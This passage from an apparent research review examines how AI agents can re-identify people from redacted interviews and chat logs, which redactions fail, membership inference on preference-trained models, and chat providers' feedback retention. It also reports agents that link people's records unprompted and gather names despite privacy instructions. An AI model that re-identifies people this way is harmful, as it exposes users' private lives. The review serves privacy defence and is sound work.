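Wen and Li's results show that an unchecked count can mislead. In their first pass, 124 interviews (9.9%) produced a candidate with high confidence, but only 61 of these candidates were named individuals. Another 60 were the published dataset itself, which the model had found online, and three were businesses. Wen and Li ran the 60 dataset cases again and found 11 more individuals. They then repeated the search up to four times for each individual, and accepted a match only if the same person came up at least three times, with high confidence at least twice. Forty-two matches passed,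 and a separate method added one more. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake every time, so some of the 43 may still be wrong.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised those who wanted anonymity to leave out identifying information. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li objects that the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. Relying on consent also means participants would have to guess which details of their work someone could trace, and this can change later, since an unpublished project becomes easier to find once the paper appears.

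### Tests with known identities

To measure error rates, researchers need records whose owners they know. Lermen and colleagues used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each member's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and asked an agent to identify the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. The researchers acknowledge that people who publish their own names are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

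They also tested how the risk grows with the amount someone writes. They took 9,781 Reddit users, separated each user's posts in a general film forum from those in more specialised film forums, and tried to match the two sets. At a confidence level where 90% of the proposed matches were right, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A single conversation stored under a code is therefore much safer than a long series, such as the 249 conversations that one annotator completed for Community Alignment.

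Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit. A language model wrote them in the style of Anthropic's interviews, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. The best agents identified 47% to 48% of the people. The six strongest set-ups were right about 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed, but about 89% to 97% of those they marked as high confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only the high-confidence ones. Without searching the web, three models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

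The gap between 48% in this test and 3.4% in the real interviews has several likely causes. More than half of the 822 people were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and all of them had public web pages. The instructions for the artificial interviews asked for as many personal details as would sound natural. Wen and Li also searched the real interviews mainly with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, so a stronger one might have found more people. Even within the artificial set, the agents on average confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

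### How far ordinary chats resemble interviews

An interview about someone's work is close to ideal for an attacker. The interviewer first asks what the person does, then draws out more with follow-up questions. Wen and Li found that the agents' searches often relied on that first exchange. A person who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals much less. But people also tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and family quarrels that they would not mention in a work interview, so a successful match could do more harm.

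Only Ko and colleagues, among these studies, directly tested ordinary chats, and their test was small. They used a language model to select 30 conversations relevant to privacy from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, leaving out those mainly about debugging code or correcting grammar. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the conversations to an agent with web access, which identified one person correctly. They could confirm this because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 users.

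One success in 30 conversations doesn't give the share of users who can be identified, because the researchers didn't know how many users had written the conversations, and the agent could combine clues from several of them. The person it found had mentioned a location, an affiliation, a research topic and publications, much like the scientists in the interviews. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group. The result shows that masked chats can be used to identify someone, but it is little evidence of how often they would identify a user with no public profile.

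Real preference data may contain many partial clues of this kind. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a scan of a large preference dataset in which more than 93% of the flagged samples contained indirect identifiers, such as ages, birth dates and invented usernames, rather than direct ones. The paper treats this as reassuring, and it probably is for that dataset, where the details mostly came from synthetic contexts. It would be less reassuring for real users, because the agents in these experiments relied on indirect details.

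### What redaction and rewriting cost

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one agent had identified before. The table gives the average success of 12 set-ups:

| Defence | People identified | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 1.50% |
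| Paraphrase the phrases that a trained model marks as risky | 48.4% | 0.91% |
| Delete those phrases | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

Masking names, the standard practice, protected people the least. The strongest agent still identified 85% of them, because a job description combined with a project and a time period can identify someone without a name. Deleting risky phrases worked much better. Wen and Li trained a small language model to find these phrases by showing it which passages had led earlier attacks to the right person, so it is uncertain how well the model works against other kinds of attack.

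False details gave the lowest average, but some agents treated the contradictions as transcription errors and found the right person anyway. False details can also point to the wrong person, who could then be blamed for someone else's opinions. When an agent had found the right person's name online but settled on another answer, that answer named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

The share of characters a defence changes is a poor measure of how much information about values it removes. Suppose someone writes that their mother has dementia and keeps leaving the gas on, and then chooses the response that recommends a care home. If the developer replaces this with "a relative has a health condition", the choice looks like a general preference for safety over independence. The lost detail explained the choice, and people who disagree about care homes in general might agree about this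 case. Substituting false details is worse, because it attaches a real choice to circumstances that never existed.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides some evidence that removing personal details does little harm to ordinary training. When the researchers removed these details from test pairs or replaced them with neutral placeholders, their reward models still ranked nearly 100% of the pairs correctly. Such high accuracy suggests that the pairs were easy, with one response clearly better whoever was asking. Someone studying a population's values would need to know whether redaction hides the reasons for disagreement on harder questions, which this test doesn't show.

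A developer can also instruct its own AI tools not to identify anyone, since a tool may do so without being asked. In another test by Ko and colleagues, agents analysed two small tables that had one person in common. When the task was ordinary data analysis, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in about 77% of cases and GPT-5 did so in 13%. A privacy instruction reduced these figures to 7% and 0%. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 97% to 92% for Claude 4.5 and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5.

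In Wen and Li's test, a privacy instruction reduced the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, but an attacker would leave it out. The instruction also didn't stop the agents from collecting the information. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in its search results.

### Publishing totals instead of conversations

A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing vote shares and other counts without the conversations. An outsider then has no text to search and no series of ratings to match. Exact totals can still expose someone in a very small group, and adding formal privacy noise to the totals addresses this. The developer's own copy of the conversations remains at risk until the developer deletes it.

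How much information is lost depends on which totals the developer publishes. Vote shares alone don't reveal disagreement that counts of repeated answers would show. When users write their own prompts, the developer also has to group conversations by topic, and a total for "care of elderly parents" would combine people in very different situations.

Developers can avoid this problem by writing the questions themselves or taking them from public sources. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which annotators compared machine-written summaries of public Reddit posts. The annotators contributed only their choices, so the text can't reveal who they are. Two linked answers to questions like these carry about two bits of information if opinion is evenly divided, compared with about 16 for two dated Netflix ratings. However, developers learn only about the questions they ask, and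 may miss the ones that matter most to their users.

### Leakage from trained models

Even a developer who never publishes its feedback may publish a model trained on it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, studied membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a piece of text tries to find out whether a model's training data contained it. They compared DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the choices, with RLHF using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For a chosen and a rejected response, their attack calculates

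π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) − π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)

where π and π_ref are, as in DPO, the probabilities under the trained model and the reference model it started from. A high score suggests that the trained model has seen this particular comparison. The table shows how often the attack would score a random comparison from the training data above a random one from outside it. Guessing would give 50%.

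| Model and data | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, answers to programming questions | 93% | 52% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 77% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 56% | 51% |

DPO leaked much more on the harder task of answering programming questions. On film reviews, where the model only had to learn to be positive, the larger model picked up the general rule quickly and showed little sign of memorising particular examples. Feng and colleagues' theory also predicts more leakage from smaller datasets. If this holds in practice, a separate model for a small minority would expose its members more than a shared model would.

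The attack is narrower than it may appear from the figures. The attacker needs the exact prompt, both responses and a suitable reference model, and learns only that the comparison was in the training data. To link it to a person, the attacker would need some other clue. The test data also contained no private choices. The programming preferences came from public vote totals, and the film preferences came from a rule that favoured positive reviews.

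Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, looked for a more serious leak, in which a model reproduces its training data. They trained Google's small model Gemini Nano-1 to complete computer code, using examples that included invented file paths with people's names. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given the beginning, produced a near copy of the rest and a model that hadn't seen the example did not. The final model rarely memorised examples used only to train the reward model. Most examples it had memorised earlier, while learning to imitate code directly, stayed memorised after RLHF. In tests with two other models, the models were more likely to memorise the preference data when trained with a method similar to DPO than with RLHF.

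Both studies suggest that a separate reward model protects people's feedback to some extent, because the assistant trains on the reward model's scores and never on the choices themselves. But the tests for leaks covered only the finished assistants. The reward model does train directly on the choices, so a developer who publishes a reward model can't rely on these results.

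## What chat services keep and what could be learned from it

Tests for leaks from published conversations and finished models do not cover the copy of the feedback that the developer keeps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their copies in help pages and privacy notices. When someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in one of their assistants, the company receives much more than the rating.

### What a rating stores

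All three companies collect the conversation along with the rating. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the entire conversation around a rated answer, including any custom styles or preferences. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes the same practice. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI reserves the right to train on the whole conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training.

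Retention periods appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected with a rating | Whole conversation, but not raw files from connected services | Whole conversation | Conversation, plus uploads and material from connected apps |
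| Kept for | 5 years | No separate period for feedback | Up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Account identifier | Removed before the company uses the feedback | Removed from some content used for training, at an unstated point | Removed from reviewed feedback |
| Human readers | A small number of training staff (stated for chats that users share for training) | Limited authorised staff and outside contractors | Specially trained teams |

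Google sometimes collects more than the rated conversation. Users can turn off a setting called Keep activity, after which Google normally holds their chats for 72 hours. If one of these users rates an answer, Google also collects their chats from the last 24 hours. Someone who asked about a rash in the morning and rates a recipe in the evening would send Google both conversations, which it may keep for up to three years.

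Choosing between two responses isn't necessarily more private than clicking thumbs up or down. According to Google's developer documentation, as Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced it, when people are asked which of two responses they prefer and choose one, Google records every prompt and response in the conversation, along with any uploads.

Deleting a chat may not delete the copy submitted with feedback. Google keeps reviewed chats even after the user deletes their activity. OpenAI removes deleted data within 30 days, except content it has already separated from the account for training. Anthropic also removes deleted chats within 30 days, but lists a separate five-year retention period for data submitted with a rating. That period took effect in October 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

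The companies' rules on who may read a rated conversation are less clear. According to its help page on consumer data, OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and it logs all such access. But OpenAI may train on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out, so the user can't easily tell whether a person might read it. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises to remove the user ID before any review, but the promise concerns chats that people share through the training setting, and rated chats reach the company by a separate route.

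### What stays linked without an account name

The companies' promises are narrower than a guarantee that nobody can connect a rating to a user, which is how users may reasonably understand "de-linked". Anthropic removes the user ID before it uses the feedback, so the link exists for some time after the click. Google requires people to sign in before they rate anything. OpenAI records when a user submits feedback, as well as their country, time zone and device.

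Even after a company removes the identifier, it may still have two copies of the same conversation, one in the feedback store and one in the user's chat history. An employee with access to both could match them by searching for a distinctive sentence. Redaction would make an exact match harder, but most of the wording would remain. Companies prevent this through access controls and promises. OpenAI, for example, promises not to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it. These protections are valuable, but they depend on the company's conduct, whereas a company that had never stored the conversation could not match it to a user.

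For research on values, it also matters whether ratings by the same person stay linked. A company could delete the user ID, which would unlink them, or replace it with a code, which would keep them linked but pseudonymous. Phrases such as "disconnected from your account" fit either practice. Anthropic adds that it doesn't combine feedback with the user's other conversations, so a researcher who follows that rule can't build up a history of one person's views. This protects users but also rules out the linked answers needed to measure lasting disagreement.

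A few ratings can still be linked to each other. If someone rates two answers in one conversation, both records contain the same text, so they clearly belong together. But the two ratings may be about different things, such as a wrong date and an unwelcome opinion, so they are a poor substitute for asking one question twice.

The ordinary thumbs rating therefore exposes a lot about the user but provides little information about their values. The company receives a conversation that may describe the user's job, family and health, but learns from the rating only whether one answer pleased them, not what they would have preferred instead.

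### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about any person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Data stored under a code are pseudonymous and remain personal data for anyone who can link the code to a person. The regulation does not cover anonymous data.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this distinction to opinions in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, and that the same coded comments can be personal data for an organisation that has the key but anonymous for a recipient that can't reasonably identify who wrote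 them. The agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

On this reasoning, a chat company that holds both the feedback and the user's chat history would struggle to call the feedback anonymous, even after removing the user ID. A contractor who receives only a rated spreadsheet formula might well hold anonymous data. A conversation about teaching the only Latin class in a small town would be different, because the text could identify the teacher.

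American litigation has shown that both how long a company keeps chats and who reads them can change. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had confirmed to users that it was keeping deleted and temporary chats. In its public response to the newspaper's demands, OpenAI pointed out that its usual 30-day deletion rule has an exception for legal duties. The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025.

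In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the newspaper and other plaintiffs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges relied on both the removal of identifiers and a protective order restricting access to the logs. Restricting access was sensible because experiments with published interviews have shown that the text alone can sometimes reveal who is speaking.

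### Learning from chats in aggregate

Companies can also study conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to find out what people do with Claude. It has four layers of privacy protection:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups that contain too few accounts or too few conversations.
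3. A language model describes each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Counting accounts as well as conversations matters because one person could otherwise fill a whole group with 100 conversations about the same rare illness. The system therefore needs data on which conversations share an account, even though the analysts who see the results don't.

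Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. An audit of that size can't rule out rare leaks, and they acknowledge that no single layer of protection guarantees privacy. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so cost is no obstacle to wide use.

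Clio estimates how common topics and tasks are, not how values are distributed. In Clio's results, for example, elder care came up more often in Japanese-language conversations than in conversations overall. This could reflect an older population, and it doesn't show whether the people asking would prefer a care home or family care.

An analyst could get closer to values by having the model record whether each user objected to the advice. The result would still be a share of conversations, so someone who argued with Claude in 20 conversations would count 20 times. Counting accounts instead would correct this. But people who ask about care homes have different parents, budgets and houses, so they may react differently even if they share the same values.

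#### Urania's formal guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, replace Clio's instructions to language models with differential privacy. Their system adds noise at three points. It first finds the centres of the groups with a private clustering method, then adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that appear too small. For each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the group's description from the most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation. The privacy losses add up:

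total ε = ε for clustering + ε for group sizes + ε for keywords

Writing the description adds nothing to the total. This guarantee holds even if the language model doesn't follow its instructions, which is the main advantage over Clio.

The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is much weaker for a frequent user's whole history. It also degrades the results in ways that matter for minority views. The private versions of the keyword list have about 200 entries, and a concern that isn't on the list can't appear in any description. Small groups may disappear. Noise can also make an empty group look large enough to publish. The system then gives that group random keywords and describes a topic that nobody raised.

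Liu and colleagues compared how well Urania's summaries and those from a simplified copy of Clio describe what people talked about. They used a copy because Clio's own code isn't public. They conclude that Urania still extracts meaningful insights, and present it as a first step. Neither Urania nor Clio estimates how values vary.

Its counting step could be adapted for this purpose. If the company asked everyone the same question, it could publish noisy counts of the answers within each topic. These counts would show vote shares for fairly large groups, but they wouldn't distinguish indifference from lasting disagreement, because the system treats every conversation as a separate record.

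#### Leaks from group summaries

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested what happens when a company publishes group summaries carelessly. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted identifying strings, such as email addresses, in about 60% of them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each summary quoted just a few conversations. Such summaries can therefore expose someone in nearly every group, though only a small fraction of users overall.

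Mehta then withheld groups with fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that matched known patterns. Measured leakage fell to zero, but some of the patterns were designed to match the planted strings, which weakens this evidence. The test also looked only for exact copies, so it would miss a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup". Clio doesn't quote conversations in its summaries, so the high leak rate doesn't apply to it.

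The experiment also gives an idea of how much a minimum group size removes. The minimum cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32, or by 41%. The remaining groups contained 93% of the planted strings, which suggests that the missing groups held only about 7% of the conversations, or roughly ten each. A minimum group size therefore hardly changes the picture of what most people discuss, but it removes many of the rarest topics, including much of what someone looking for unusual needs would want to find.

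### People who rate and people who don't

Even if a company recovered the value distribution of everyone who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, it would still not know the distribution among all its users, because people choose whether to click. Suppose 20% of users dislike it when an assistant recommends care homes, and 5% of those users rate the answer. The other 80% like the answer, but only 1% of them rate it.

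| | Share of users | Chance of rating | Ratings per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike the answer | 20% | 5% | 10 |
| Like the answer | 80% | 1% | 8 |

Thumbs-down clicks make up 56% of the ratings, although four in five users like the answer. Collecting more ratings won't fix this mismatch. Of every 1,000 users, 982 leave no rating, and without any assumption about them, the share of users who dislike the answer could be anywhere from 1% to 99.2%.

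A company can reduce the problem by giving more weight to ratings from groups that rate less often. It could group users, for example, by country and device, data that OpenAI collects. This works only if raters and non-raters within each group hold similar views. The company must also link the ratings to account data, at least until it has calculated the weights.

The collection rules may distort the sample further. Someone who knows that rating an answer sends in the whole conversation has a good reason not to rate one about their mother's dementia, so ratings may be scarcest on the subjects where values matter most. Whole organisations can also be missing, because the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off ratings for all its members, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

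When researchers recruit people and ask for their judgements, the feedback doesn't depend on an answer annoying or delighting someone. The Community Alignment dataset used recruited annotators, and the median annotator made 67 linked comparisons. That is enough to examine how one person's choices fit together, which a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't show. But people still chose to become annotators, and they may differ from those who use a chatbot every day.

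A company can combine the two approaches by inviting a random sample of its own users. It then knows how many declined. If 1,000 receive an invitation, 700 answer and 350 of those choose A, the share of all 1,000 who would choose A must lie between 35% and 65%. That range is still wide, but far narrower than the range from voluntary thumbs ratings.

### One question, three designs

Suppose a service wants to know how much its users disagree about the care-home question, where response A recommends the move and response B recommends staying at home. Its users are the 75/25 population, in which most people lean slightly towards A and a quarter firmly prefer B, but the service doesn't know this. Either response will do if users are indifferent, but if they disagree, the assistant should perhaps ask about the family's wishes before recommending anything. In each design below, the service writes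 the question itself, so it doesn't need to collect users' conversations.

**Unlinked votes.** The service asks 2,000 randomly chosen users once each. It keeps a list of the people invited so that nobody can vote twice, but stores the list separately from the votes and records neither the account nor the time with a vote. It finds that 50% choose A, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. A thief who stole the votes would learn how many people chose each response. The service has an accurate vote share, but with only one vote from each user, it can't tell whether its users disagree.

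**A consenting panel.** The service asks 400 volunteers the same question twice, a few weeks apart, and reverses the order of the responses the second time. About 254 of them should give the same answer both times, compared with 200 if everyone were indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues' measure of lasting disagreement, τ, would be about 0.27, with a standard error of 0.05. The service has to keep each person's first answer with a way to contact them until they answer again. It can then delete the codes and contact details and keep only the totals.

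Anthropic already runs something like a consenting panel, but collects much more. People who take part in several of its interview studies agree that Anthropic may analyse their responses together and combine them with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Anthropic stores the interviews for up to five years and removes the user ID when its teams read them directly. The interviews could reveal why people hold their views, which two votes can't, but a service that only wants to measure disagreement on one question doesn't need them.

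**An agreement bit.** Each phone shows its owner the question twice, compares the answers on the device and reports only whether they match, with noise at ε = 1. The service never learns which response anyone preferred, and can't be sure whether any one person changed their mind. This method needs about 1,900 people to match the accuracy of the 400-person panel. With 400, the standard error of τ would be about 0.11. The service also needs the vote share, which it can get from other users' unlinked votes.

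People who use this design must trust the app to do what the company promises, and the same company usually writes the app. Outside experts could check what the app does if the company published the code.

A linked panel can help a service detect bias caused by people dropping out between the two questions. Suppose 90% of people with firm views return, but only 60% of those with mild ones. The estimate of τ would then rise from 0.27 to 0.32, exaggerating the disagreement. The service could notice the problem because about 45% of those who returned would have chosen A in the first round, compared with 60% of those who dropped out. With the agreement bit, the first answers never leave the phones, so the service would see only that some reports were missing.

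| Design | People needed | What the service learns | What it holds about each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked votes | 2,000 | Vote share | One choice, with no account or conversation |
| Consenting panel | 400 | Vote share, lasting disagreement and signs of selective dropout | Two linked choices and contact details until the second answer, then only totals |
| Agreement bit | 1,900, plus unlinked votes from others | Lasting disagreement | One noisy report of whether two answers matched |

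For the care-home question, the panel seems the best choice. Few people would be harmed if the service briefly knew their answers, and the check for dropouts is useful. The agreement bit makes more sense for questions about abortion or religion, where people may refuse to answer the company or answer falsely. Neither design would show which response has the higher average utility. A third round of questions and more panel members could show that, while the phones would need new instructions before anyone answered.
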